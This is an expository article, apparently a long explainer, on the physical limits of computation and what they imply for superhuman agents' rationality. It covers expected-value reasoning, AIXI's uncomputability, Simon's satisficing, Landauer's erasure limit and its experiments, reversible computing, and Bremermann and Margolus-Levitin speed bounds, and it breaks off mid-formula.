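# Physical limits of computation and how far superhuman agents must fall short of ideal rationality

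## Ideal rationality, and why any real agent falls short of it

The physical limits of computation are the limits that the laws of physics place on how much information a piece of matter can hold, how fast it can process that information, and how little energy the processing can take. They apply to anything that computes, including human brains and data centres. They therefore limit an agent's deliberation, the computation it performs before it acts.

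Decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, mostly ignores the computation needed to make a choice. Its standard model is an ideally rational agent, which always picks the best option given what it knows, no matter how much computation it takes to find that option. No human is ideally rational, and neither is a superhuman agent, meaning an artificial agent that outperforms the best humans across most tasks. We can partly quantify how far short a superhuman agent must fall by estimating both the computation that ideal choice would take and the computation that matter could supply.

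### What ideal rationality requires

An ideally rational agent has coherent probabilities, misses no logical consequence of what it knows, and chooses the action with the highest expected value.

Probabilities are coherent when they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the rules: no possibility has a negative probability, the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1, and the probability of a claim is the sum over the possibilities in which it is true. When evidence arrives, the agent drops every possibility that conflicts with it to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to 1 again. Breaking the rules can be expensive. Suppose someone is 75% confident of a claim and 30% confident of its negation, and treats those numbers as fair prices for bets. She will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket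 worth $100 if it is false. She has spent $105, exactly one ticket pays out, and she is $5 poorer whatever happens. (A person who hates gambling might refuse both tickets, so some philosophers prefer a different argument: incoherent probabilities are always less accurate, overall, than some coherent set she could have had instead.)

The requirement about logical consequences is much harder to meet. Philosophers call it logical omniscience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates it with a case from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which someone has to bet on a remote digit of pi. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so a coherent bettor must give the right digit probability 1 and the other nine 0. That would mean computing the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the effort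 of thinking, and suspected, but could not prove, that any attempt would end in paradox. The statistician I. J. Good later suggested treating the bet as a guessing game against an accomplice who knows the digit and is holding it back. The bettor's uncertainty is then coherent, but only because it is about the accomplice rather than about pi.

Expected value is an average. For an action *a*, multiply the value V of each possible outcome *s* by its probability if the agent takes that action, and add up the results:

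EV(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(s)

An even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 has an expected value of €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected value falls to zero. Value need not be measured in money. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing expected value on some numerical scale. One of these conditions is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

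### How the work grows

Suppose a café owner is deciding whether to open a second branch, and the decision depends on ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the rent will rise and whether a rival will open across the street. Together, the possible answers make 2^10 = 1,024 cases. The owner needs a probability and a value for each case, both for opening the branch and for not opening it.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so ten bits pick out one of 1,024 cases. An operation is one elementary step of a computation, which may be changing a single bit or doing a whole multiplication, depending on the definition. A FLOP, the usual unit for AI computation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers of limited precision. Calculating one expected value in this problem takes 1,024 multiplications and 1,023 additions, or about 2,000 FLOP, which a phone does in far less than a thousandth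 of a second.

Each additional uncertainty doubles the work. Twenty uncertainties produce about a million cases, and a hundred produce about 1.3 × 10^30. With a hundred, a machine performing 10^18 FLOP per second would need about 80,000 years to evaluate each option. Going from ten uncertainties to a hundred multiplies the work by about 10^27.

This growth is exponential, meaning the size of the problem, *n*, is in the exponent, as in 2^n. In polynomial growth, *n* is raised to a fixed power, as in n^3.

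| Size of problem (n) | Steps if growth is n^3 | Steps if growth is 2^n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 8,000 | about 1 million |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 1 million | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

A computer a thousand times faster can handle a problem ten times as large if the required computation grows as n^3, but only about ten more uncertainties if it grows as 2^n.

Some decisions are easier. If the café owner's ten uncertainties did not affect one another, and each added or subtracted a fixed amount from the profit, she could do ten small calculations instead of working through 1,024 cases. The full count applies when any uncertainty may interact with any other and she uses exhaustive search, which means checking every possibility to find the best option. Most real decisions have some structure that reduces the work, but rarely as much as in the simple case.

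### AIXI, the formal limit

Unlike the café owner, a fully general agent would have to begin without a list of what might matter. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described how such an agent should choose. His agent, now known as AIXI, uses Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction to assign probabilities and decision theory to pick the best action given those probabilities.

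The agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. At the start the agent has no idea what the environment is like, so it treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, that is, every rule for turning actions into observations and rewards that a computer program could follow. It then mixes their predictions:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w_ν × ν(percepts | actions)

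Here ν (the Greek letter nu) is one environment, w_ν is its weight, and a percept is an observation together with its reward. Simpler environments get more weight. Roughly, each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program gets about 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program gets about 1/1,000,000. As percepts come in, the same updating rule as before lowers the weight of hypotheses that predicted something else.

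Besides computing the mixture, the agent has to plan. It considers each action it could take, each percept that might follow, each action it could take after that, and so on to its horizon. Working back from the end, it averages over percepts and takes the maximum over actions. With only two actions and two percepts per turn, there are 4^10 possible futures over ten turns, or about a million.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind, 2026). A specialist may well do better in any single environment, and the weights depend somewhat on the choice of programming language. Because AIXI is uncomputable, its hypotheses also don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. Later work has tried to close this gap.

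It is uncomputable because the agent has to know what each program would output next to weigh the hypotheses, and some programs run forever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can distinguish these in every case from programs that run for a long time and then produce output. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and its estimate of the mixture will rise towards the true value, but it can never determine how large the remaining error is.

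In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that AIXI, as Hutter first defined it, is not even limit computable. A quantity is limit computable if some program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. They argue that any useful ideal of a perfect agent should at least meet this standard. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly equal value. Either choice is then harmless, but a program may never discover that the values are equal, because its estimates can keep changing which action ranks higher. The other obstacle is that the original formula for long-run value counts only futures in which the interaction never ends, and it is harder to establish that a program will produce output forever than that it will stop.

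Leike and Hutter address both obstacles by rewriting the value formula and accepting any action within a small margin, ε, of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable but still not computable in the ordinary sense, because no program can deliver even a nearly optimal action and certify that it has finished. If the agent already knows the true probabilities of its environment, a nearly optimal policy is computable, but computing it takes too many resources. The computable substitute that Hutter proposed in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) has the same problem, since its running time grows exponentially.

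### Simon's objection to "economic man"

Economists had their own ideal agent long before AIXI. Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* described "economic man" as someone with impressively full knowledge of his circumstances, stable preferences, and enough skill in computation to find the option that ranks highest on them. Simon argued that this standard is too demanding. The chooser has to put a value on every possible outcome, which rules out unanticipated consequences, then rank all the outcomes consistently and attach definite probabilities to them. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations, or could, when facing a choice of any complexity.

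In Simon's example, someone selling a house receives offers day by day and must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Simon derives the optimal minimum price, but calculating it takes nearly complete information about the probabilities of offers on all future days. An ordinary seller starts with a high price, watches what people offer, and adjusts the price until an acceptable bid arrives. Simon called this satisficing, which means searching until you find an option that is good enough. In a 1956 sequel, quoted in Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017), he wrote that real organisms have "neither the senses nor the wits" to find an optimal path.

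Simon also tried to measure how much this reduces the search. He roughly estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, can go about 10^24 different ways. When he looked for a clearly winning position instead of the best possible one, he could examine two middle-game positions with fewer than 100 lines of play each. One person's experiment with two positions is too little evidence to rely on the exact figures, but later studies also found that expert players seldom consider as many as 100 branches before a move.

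None of this makes ideal rationality incoherent. The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Kozyreva recount that Simon thought the theory belonged in "Platonic heaven" and objected to using it to describe anyone on earth. But the evidence was about people, so it leaves open whether the objection holds for a machine far more capable than any human.

In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, a paper from the 1970s, Simon considered the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The best route can in principle be found by listing them all, but twenty cities already allow about 6 × 10^16 round trips, and Simon judged that the number would grow too fast for computers "present and prospective". Yet he conceded that it is not logically necessary for people to fall short of the optimum in most real problems. It is "simply a rather obvious empirical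 fact", a mismatch between a very complicated world and people's modest equipment for thinking about it. Better equipment might narrow the mismatch.

A faster machine would not get much closer to ideal choice by exhaustive search. Simon's chess figure works out at about 32 options per move, so a machine a million times faster could look only four moves further ahead, two for each player. Computers later beat every human at chess without checking every possible line of play. Genewein and colleagues observe that brute-force search fails in nearly every domain beyond toy problems, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more cleverly. A machine can therefore be far better than any human at a task and still be far from certain of the best move. Simon's objection still applies to machines as a claim about optimal choice, but it does not limit how good their choices can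 be short of the optimum.

### Uncomputable, too costly or unknown

An agent can miss the best action for three quite different reasons, and more computing power helps with only one of them.

Some problems are uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case, however large or fast the machine, though particular cases may be easy. Examples are choosing the action AIXI would choose and determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

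An agent can lack information and still be ideally rational. A bidder in a sealed auction does not know the rival bids and cannot work them out by thinking harder. The ideal bidder assigns probabilities to them and makes the bid with the highest expected value, which may still lose. Missing information does make an agent fall short of economic man, who was assumed to have nearly complete knowledge. It also adds computation, because the agent has to decide which facts are worth finding out.

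Sometimes a method exists but takes too many steps. Genewein and colleagues list complexity among the limits on superintelligent AI, separately from logic and ignorance. They add that complexity limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods often do well with far less computation.

Whether a calculation is feasible depends partly on the computer. Checking 2^50 cases would have taken a 1955 computer thousands of years, but takes a present-day AI chip seconds. Hardware cannot improve without end, though, because each operation takes time, erasing information releases heat, memory takes up space and energy, and the matter and energy within reach are finite. These physical limits cap the number of operations any agent could perform. The number a problem needs depends instead on the problem and on the best method for solving it, so finding a better method can sometimes make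 an infeasible calculation feasible.

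## The minimum energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it discards information. The minimum heat per erased bit, now known as Landauer's limit, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Erasing one bit is a much smaller operation than a FLOP. Some computations can avoid erasing bits almost entirely, so the limit constrains them very little.

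### Deriving the limit

A box with a partition down the middle and a single gas particle inside can store one bit. The box stores a 0 if the particle is on the left and a 1 if it is on the right. It stands in a room at temperature T. Erasing the bit means resetting it to 0 by a procedure that works wherever the particle started.

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. If W arrangements are equally likely, the entropy is k ln W. Before the reset, the particle could be on either side, so W is 2 and the entropy is k ln 2. Afterwards, it can only be on the left, so W is 1 and the entropy is zero. (Each side also contains many possible positions, but their number is the same before and after, so it cancels when we calculate the change in entropy.) The reset therefore lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2.

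By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and the room does not fall on average. The room must therefore gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q flowing into a room at temperature T raises the room's entropy by Q/T, which gives

Q/T ≥ k ln 2, and so Q ≥ kT ln 2.

A piston shows where this heat comes from. Take out the partition, so that the particle can roam the whole volume V, and push a piston slowly from the right-hand wall to the middle. A single particle exerts an average pressure of kT/V, so halving the volume takes work of

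∫ (kT/V′) dV′ from V/2 to V = kT ln 2.

The room keeps the particle's temperature steady, so the particle's average energy stays the same and all the work leaves as heat. Once the partition is back in place and the piston is withdrawn, the particle is on the left, whichever side it started on.

Someone who already knew the particle was on the right could move it to the left, which requires no minimum amount of energy. But they would have to store that knowledge somewhere, and that record would then hold the bit that the box had lost.

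At 300 K, about room temperature, kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) uses this figure as a benchmark for how efficiently a machine could learn. The café owner with a hundred interacting uncertainties had about 1.3 × 10^30 cases to check. If each check erased just one bit, checking them all would take at least about 3.6 × 10^9 joules, or 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

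Cooling the computer below the temperature of its surroundings does not reduce the total energy needed. At 3 K each erasure releases a hundredth of the heat it would at 300 K, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule from 3 K to a room at 300 K, which cancels the saving. Only colder surroundings would help, such as those in a much older universe.

Ordinary logic discards information too. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both input bits are 1. The other three input combinations all produce 0, so the input can't be recovered from a 0. If all four combinations are equally likely and the gate keeps only its output, each operation loses about 1.2 bits on average. An operation is logically reversible if its input can always be recovered from its output, and Landauer's limit applies to operations that are not logically reversible.

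Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague at IBM, pointed out that whether erasing a bit raises total entropy depends on whether the bit is random. Erasing a random bit moves entropy from the memory to the room, and the total need not rise. In a normal computation, the input determines the bits, so their entropy is already zero and the k ln 2 that goes into the room is a net increase. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, first published in 2003, Bennett (2011) compares this waste to letting a gas expand without making it do any work, then using work to compress it again.

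### Testing it with one particle

For fifty years nobody tested the limit directly, partly because 10^-21 joules is so little heat. Experimenters now avoid this problem by calculating the heat from a particle's path and the forces acting on it.

A group in Lyon reported the first such test in 2012. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives their fuller account. They floated a glass bead two micrometres across in water and switched a laser beam between two points about a micrometre apart, 10,000 times a second. This created two wells that attract the bead, the left standing for 0 and the right for 1. At high laser power, the barrier between the wells exceeds 8 kT, and the bead hops across it by chance only about once in 50 minutes.

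To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier to about 2.2 kT and moved the whole water cell, so that the flow dragged the bead towards the left well. Then they stopped the flow and raised the barrier. They repeated this a few hundred times at each setting, with half the runs starting from each side. The average heat fell as the push got longer. Extrapolating to an infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, compared with a theoretical 0.69 kT.

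That is close, but the result depends on which runs and what heat the group counted. Up to about 5% of the beads escaped while the barrier was rising, and the averages include only runs in which the push had succeeded. The group also did not measure the heat from moving the barrier. Simulations suggested that this heat and another small term came to about a tenth of the limit.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, controlled the wells more tightly. Every hundredth of a second, a camera photographed a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide, and a computer applied a voltage that pushed the particle as a double well would. Because they didn't have to shape a laser beam, they could make the barrier 13 kT high, and erasure was complete. The extrapolated energy needed for erasure was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

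Their control experiment is more convincing. They raised and lowered the barrier in the same way but left out the tilt that drives the particle to one side. The particle could still end up on either side, so no information was lost, and the extrapolated work was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The extra work in erasure came from reducing two possible states to one.

In both experiments, some individual runs required less energy than kT ln 2, and a few even drew heat from the water, because random collisions sometimes push the particle in the right direction. The limit applies only to the average across runs.

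Erasing a bit can take less than kT ln 2 if the memory's two wells differ in size. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment that showed this, and the derivation allows for it. If the 0 well is larger than the 1 well, resetting to 0 gives the particle more room, which offsets part of the lost entropy. Writing a random bit into such a memory then takes correspondingly more energy, so a full cycle of writing and erasing saves no energy.

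### An erasure below the limit, and the quantum tests

In February 2026, Dago and Bellon reported in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* that they had erased a bit using 0.54 kT of energy, 78% of Landauer's limit. They stored the bit in the position of a tiny vibrating beam, left or right of centre. An electronic circuit tracked the beam's position and switched the force on it to create a potential well on each side. Normally the circuit switched the force the instant the beam crossed the centre. When they delayed the switch slightly, each crossing drew energy out of the beam and cooled it, and a colder bit takes less energy to erase.

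They do not conclude that the limit is wrong. To delay the switch, the circuit has to record which side the beam came from, and this memory is part of the system. With a very long delay, the measured work would fall to zero while the circuit held a complete copy of the bit, and erasing that copy would take exactly kT ln 2 of energy. The result shows how easy it is to get a figure below the limit by not counting part of the system.

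Landauer's principle needs a more general form for quantum systems, because a memory and its surroundings can share correlations that have no classical counterpart. *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018) tested the principle with a single trapped ion and found that it holds when the calculation includes these correlations.

The newest quantum test involves many particles at once. In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (2024; published in *Nature Physics* in 2025), Aimet, Tajik and colleagues prepared two parallel clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms that could exchange atoms through a barrier. They raised the barrier within about two milliseconds to separate the clouds, then followed them for up to 65 milliseconds. To see the state at a given moment, they released the atoms and photographed the interference pattern, then started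 again with fresh clouds. They treated one stretch of the clouds as the "system" and the rest as its "environment", and calculated the change in the system's entropy, the energy that went into the environment and the correlations between the two. These quantities balanced as the theory predicts.

That experiment supports the general thermodynamic relations from which the kT ln 2 limit follows, in a system far more complicated than a bead in a trap. It did not involve erasing a bit, so it provides no new measurement of the limit itself.

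### Why fast or reliable erasure costs more

Only an infinitely slow erasure reaches the limit. Dragging a bead through water twice as fast meets twice the resistance over the same distance, and so produces twice the heat. For slow erasures the average cost is roughly

kT × (ln 2 + B/τ),

where τ is the time taken and B depends on the device. For the bead in Lyon, B was about 8 seconds. An erasure lasting ten seconds therefore cost about 1.5 kT, twice the limit. Smaller and less viscous devices do much better at speed.

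Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) found in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* that very fast erasure takes more work. They used a vibrating beam like Dago and Bellon's, which swings about 1,090 times a second and takes about two swings to exchange heat with the air. If the erasure is shorter than that, the heat has no time to escape. Squeezing two states into one then doubles the temperature of the memory and takes kT of work instead of 0.69 kT. Moving the beam takes additional work. For an erasure lasting a single swing, just under a millisecond, they calculated that an idealized procedure would take about 2.1 kT in total, or three times Landauer's limit.

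Speed also causes mistakes, because a hot memory can jump back over the barrier. Simply merging the wells and sliding them back failed badly at high speed. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network on a simulation to find better ways of moving the wells, then tested them on the real beam. The learned procedures failed 0.1% to 1% of the time and used much less work, though better ones may exist.

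Reliability has a price even without any hurry. If an erasure succeeds with probability p, the minimum is

kT × [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

A procedure that leaves the bit to chance (p = 0.5) can require no energy. The minimum is 0.19 kT at 80% success and 0.49 kT at 95%, and it approaches 0.69 kT as success becomes certain. The bit must then stay where it was set. Each extra kT of barrier makes accidental hops about 2.7 times rarer, so a bead that stays in place for 50 minutes behind a barrier of 8 kT would need about 20 kT to stay for ten years. A machine can in principle recover the energy it uses to raise barriers, but most electronics turns it into heat.

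### Norton's objections

The philosopher of physics John Norton has argued for more than two decades that the whole subject rests on poor foundations. One of his complaints is that the reasoning is circular. This complaint goes back to a thought experiment by James Clerk Maxwell, who imagined a tiny demon that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so creates a temperature difference without doing any work, which would break the second law of thermodynamics. Bennett answered in 1982 that the demon must eventually erase its records of the molecules, and that the heat from erasing them cancels its gains.

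Norton and John Earman replied with a dilemma. If the demon is an ordinary physical system that obeys the second law, it cannot break the law, and talk of information adds nothing. If it does not obey the law, the energy required for erasure needs an independent justification, and nobody has supplied one. Bennett largely accepts the first half. He calls Landauer's principle "a straightforward consequence or restatement of the Second Law" but defends it as useful because it corrects a mistake that even John von Neumann made, which was to think that every measurement or logical step must dissipate about kT. The charge of circularity matters little for working out how much computation is possible, because a limit that follows from the second law is as secure as the law itself.

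A second objection concerns probability. In *Too Good to be True*, Norton (2025) points out that a gas particle wanders between the two halves of an open box, whereas a stored bit stays where it is. Saying that the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 describes only our ignorance of its value. He is right that the usual derivation goes from this ignorance to a claim about heat without justification. But his own calculation, which counts the microscopic states that a reset has to accommodate, gives at least k ln 2 of new entropy when the two memory states are the same size, whatever probabilities we assign them. That agrees with Bennett's view that erasing a known bit is wasteful.

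James Ladyman and three colleagues tried to make the derivation more rigorous in 2007. They suppose that a device can erase a bit without raising the total entropy, and connect it to an engine containing one gas particle. A partition traps the particle on one side, the device records which side, and a piston moves in on the empty side. The gas then expands, doing kT ln 2 of work with heat from the room. Erasing the record returns the engine and the device to their starting states. If erasure didn't raise the total entropy, the engine could repeat this cycle and keep turning heat into work, which would violate the second law.

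Norton answered that the steps allowed in this proof are enough to break the second law. If detecting and shifting the particle dissipates no energy, a machine could check where the particle is, move it if it is on the right, and so erase the bit without dissipating energy. Ladyman and Robertson (2013) replied in *Landauer Defended* that this requires a bit to control an operation on itself. In a controlled operation, one bit determines what happens to another and keeps its own value. If a separate bit controls the shift, it keeps a record of where the particle was, so the erasure is incomplete.

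Bennett makes a related point about a demon whose program has one routine for "left" and another for "right". Each routine can be reversible on its own. But when both return to the same starting instruction, the machine's state no longer records which one it came from, so merging the two paths discards a bit just as erasing it would.

### The problem of fluctuations

Norton's most serious objection concerns the piston. To balance the pressure of one particle, the piston has to be so light that molecular collisions knock it about too. In *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation*, Norton (2013) calculates that its height would vary by as much as its average height, so the piston would move at random instead of performing the slow, gentle compression in the derivation.

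He generalizes this to every step of every molecular process. A step that creates no entropy is as likely to run backwards as forwards. A step must create k ln r of entropy for the odds to be r to 1 that it is finished rather than back at the start. Odds of 20 to 1 require 3k, and odds of 7.2 × 10^10 to 1 require 25k, whereas Landauer's limit is 0.69k. These amounts are the same whether or not the step erases anything. On this view, the minimum entropy a computation must create depends on how many steps it has and how reliable they must be, not on its logic.

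Bennett had already described designs meant to avoid such energy losses. One is a "Brownian" computer, in which random collisions move the machinery back and forth along a single path of states and a weak force makes it drift forwards. The weaker the force, the less energy each step wastes. Norton objects that this drift is like a gas spreading into an empty space, a standard example of an irreversible process. He also observes that the design in effect turns the whole computation into one long step, so it doesn't need to expend energy to complete each small one. The two accounts disagree less here than their tone suggests. The Brownian computer uses less energy but runs more slowly. With no force at all, a random walk needs around 10^12 jumps to advance a million steps.

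The philosopher Wayne Myrvold attempted another answer in *Shakin' All Over* (2020), which derives the limit from statistical mechanics without assuming that any process is reversible. If one procedure sends two distinguishable states to the same final state, the dissipation can be very small for one of them, but the average over both is at least k ln 2. Myrvold also argues that fluctuations do not prevent a process from coming as close to reversible as we like.

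In *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"*, Myrvold and Norton (2023) agree that their earlier results are compatible. Myrvold counts only the entropy created in the memory and its heat bath, while Norton counts all the entropy created, including by whatever moves the walls and fields.

The laboratory tests cannot settle this disagreement, because they leave out the same things as Myrvold. Jun and colleagues deliberately excluded the camera, the computer and the lighting, all of which use enormously more energy than the particle. If Norton is right, the true minimum energy for erasing a bit is higher, and computers may not be able to save energy by avoiding erasure. But the energy he says is needed is per step, so a machine in which one large clock advanced a billion bits at a time would presumably use very little for each bit.

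### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing replaces each operation that discards information with one that keeps enough to recover the inputs. A reversible version of the AND gate acts on three bits. It leaves the two inputs unchanged and flips the third bit if both inputs are 1. Applying it again undoes the flip. Gates like this can carry out any computation, but each one leaves extra bits behind, and erasing them at the end would cancel the energy savings.

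Bennett solved this in 1973. His method has three stages:

1. Run the computation forwards, keeping a record of every step.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory. Copying onto a blank is reversible, since comparing the copy with the original can restore the blank.
3. Run the computation backwards, using the record to undo each step, until the working memory is as it was at the start.

Only the input and the answer remain, so a computation of a trillion steps that produces a one-bit answer need not erase a trillion bits. If the machine later reuses the space, it must spend energy to erase the answer, and also the input if nothing can regenerate it.

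The simple version takes about twice as long as the original program but can need far more memory. A program that runs for 10^12 steps in 10^9 bits of memory may need 10^12 bits or more to store its history. In 1989 Bennett showed how to save memory by taking more time. The machine computes the first half of the program and saves the result, computes the second half from there, then undoes the first half. This takes three half-runs instead of two, and each half can be split in the same way. With 1,024 segments, the machine stores about 11 intermediate results at a time instead of 1,024, but it carries out 3^10 = 59,049 segment runs, about 58 times as many as the original. Splitting into more parts at each level saves time but uses more memory. Later work showed that a reversible machine can manage with about the same memory as an ordinary one, though it may take exponentially longer.

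Blank memory is a resource. Takahashi and Hayashi show that an agent supplied with blank bits could, in theory, record any amount of information about the world with almost no heat. But those bits must first be blanked, and the supply is limited. An agent that keeps observing the world must find more memory or erase some of its records, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit. It can avoid this erasure in its own deliberation by reversing the intermediate steps and keeping the conclusion.

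### Slow steps and errors

Reversible logic saves energy only if the hardware also runs gently. Electronic circuits store bits as charge. Connecting a capacitor C to a voltage V through a resistance R all at once wastes CV²/2 as heat, however small the resistance. Raising the voltage gradually over a time t, much longer than RC, wastes only about

CV² × RC/t.

If t is 100 times RC, the loss falls to a fiftieth. The circuit can then return the charge to the power supply just as gradually. As with the bead in water, halving the speed halves the energy lost per step.

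The trade-off favours large, slow machines. Suppose the energy wasted per step is proportional to speed. A machine with 100 times as many processors and the same power supply can run each one at a tenth of the speed, and so does ten times as much computing in total. This helps with work that splits into independent parts, such as checking many options, but a single long chain of reasoning takes ten times as long.

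Errors set a minimum on the energy a computer must dissipate, however slowly it runs. In principle, billiard balls colliding on a frictionless table could compute at full speed without dissipating any energy, but the slightest disturbance would ruin the calculation. Real hardware has to find and correct its errors, and the record of which bits went wrong is new random information. Running the program backwards cannot remove this record, because the program did not produce it, so the machine has to erase it, which dissipates energy.

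Correcting rare errors can take little energy. If a bit flips by accident once in a million steps, a million steps produce about 21 bits of randomness, so the minimum energy for correcting them is 21 kT ln 2, compared with a million kT ln 2 for erasing a bit at every step. This is only a lower bound, and the correcting machinery also makes errors. Bennett judged that the thermodynamics of error correction was "in its infancy". The trapped-ion experiment suggests that each erasure would release more heat in a quantum computer, because of correlations between the quantum bits and their surroundings.

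### Reversible hardware

The chemical reactions that copy DNA into RNA in a cell can run in either direction, and Bennett considers them close to reversible in practice. In electronics, Michael Frank's *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that moved charge through a resistor without erasing any known information. It released far less heat than kT ln 2, as the theory of reversible computing requires.

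Whole circuits are much harder because the power supply has to take energy back as well as deliver it. It usually does this with a resonator that passes energy back and forth, and the supply's own losses reduce the saving. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing demonstrated a silicon test chip that recovers part of the energy its circuits use.

Chips that recover some of their switching energy can be worthwhile long before Landauer's limit matters. In 2014 Jun and colleagues put the energy of the most efficient switching operations at about 1,000 kT. A circuit that recovered 90% of this would use a tenth of the power but still give off more than 100 times the minimum heat for erasing a bit.

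## The maximum speed and memory of a piece of matter

Landauer's limit concerns heat, and a reversible computer can avoid most of that heat by erasing very little information. A computer's maximum speed and memory depend on quantum mechanics, relativity and, in extreme cases, gravity. Between 1962 and 2000, researchers used these theories to estimate both limits for a kilogram of matter. The estimates are enormous, and some rest on weaker arguments than their precision suggests.

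### Bremermann's limit

The mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann asked whether a fast enough computer could use brute force to solve search problems in which the number of possibilities grows exponentially. In 1962 he conjectured that no machine or living thing can process more than about 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. He used "process" to mean sending a bit through a channel inside the machine, such as the connection between memory and processor.

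His argument starts from the fact that a computer must represent each bit physically. Suppose a component stands for 1 when it holds a small amount of energy ΔE, and for 0 when it holds none. A machine with energy E can then represent E/ΔE bits at once, and E can't exceed mc², the energy equivalent of its mass. To read a bit, the machine has to detect whether ΔE is present. Bremermann took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that this needs a time of at least h/ΔE, where h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds). Using less energy per bit gives more bits but slower reading, and the two effects cancel:

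bits per second ≤ (mc²/ΔE) × (ΔE/h) = mc²/h.

For one kilogram, this comes to 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second. Bremermann rounded the figure up, but he thought a real computer would fall short of it because some of the mass would have to serve as measuring equipment and some of the capacity would be used to guard against errors.

The weak point is his reading of the uncertainty principle. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had shown in 1961 that an energy can be measured precisely in a short time. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd writes that the principle instead limits how quickly a system can change. A system whose energy has a spread of ΔE needs at least h/(4ΔE) to reach a state that can always be distinguished from the original by measurement. Critics also objected that different states can have the same energy. For example, a photon's polarization can carry a bit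 without affecting its energy, so the number of energy levels does not determine how many bits a system can hold.

In *Minimal Energy Requirements in Communication* (1996), Rolf Landauer disputed the premise that moving information must take energy. He proposed ways of sending bits that have no unavoidable minimum energy per bit, and complained that earlier analyses had treated one special kind of electromagnetic transmission as the general case. He was scathing about quick derivations of this sort. Anders Sandberg's *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999) quotes him as saying "Anyone can write E = h/t on a napkin", and the problem is that people publish such derivations.

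Bekenstein and Schiffer, in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* (1990), judged that later work had partly vindicated Bremermann, since other arguments also lead to a communication rate proportional to energy. They thought his limit matters mainly for short bursts of signal rather than for steady transmission.

### The Margolus-Levitin bound

A theorem has since replaced the conjecture. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Margolus and Levitin asked how soon a quantum system can reach a state fully distinguishable from its present one, meaning that some measurement would always tell the two apart.

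A quantum system usually has no single exact energy. Its state combines several components, each with a definite energy E_n and a probability p_n. Each component behaves like a clock hand that turns at a rate proportional to its energy, so that after a time t it has turned through an angle

x_n = 2πE_n t/h.

If all the hands turned at the same rate, nothing observable would change. The new state is fully distinguishable from the old one when the hands, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out, which means that the averages of cos x_n and sin x_n are both zero.

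The proof needs only one more fact, which is that cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x) for every x from zero upwards. Averaging both sides over the components makes the cosine and sine terms vanish and leaves

0 ≥ 1 − (2/π) × (2πEt/h), and so t ≥ h/4E.

Here E is the system's average energy, measured from the lowest energy it can have. A system can reach this speed if it is in an equal superposition of a state with zero energy and a state with energy 2E. The phase of the first state stays fixed while the phase of the second makes half a turn in exactly h/(4E).

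If an operation is a change from one state to a fully distinguishable one, a kilogram of matter with all its energy available can perform at most 4mc²/h = 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. That is four times Bremermann's figure. The comparison flatters the new bound a little, because the fastest system only swings back and forth between two states. Margolus and Levitin show that a system cycling through N distinguishable states needs at least

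(N − 1)/N × h/2E

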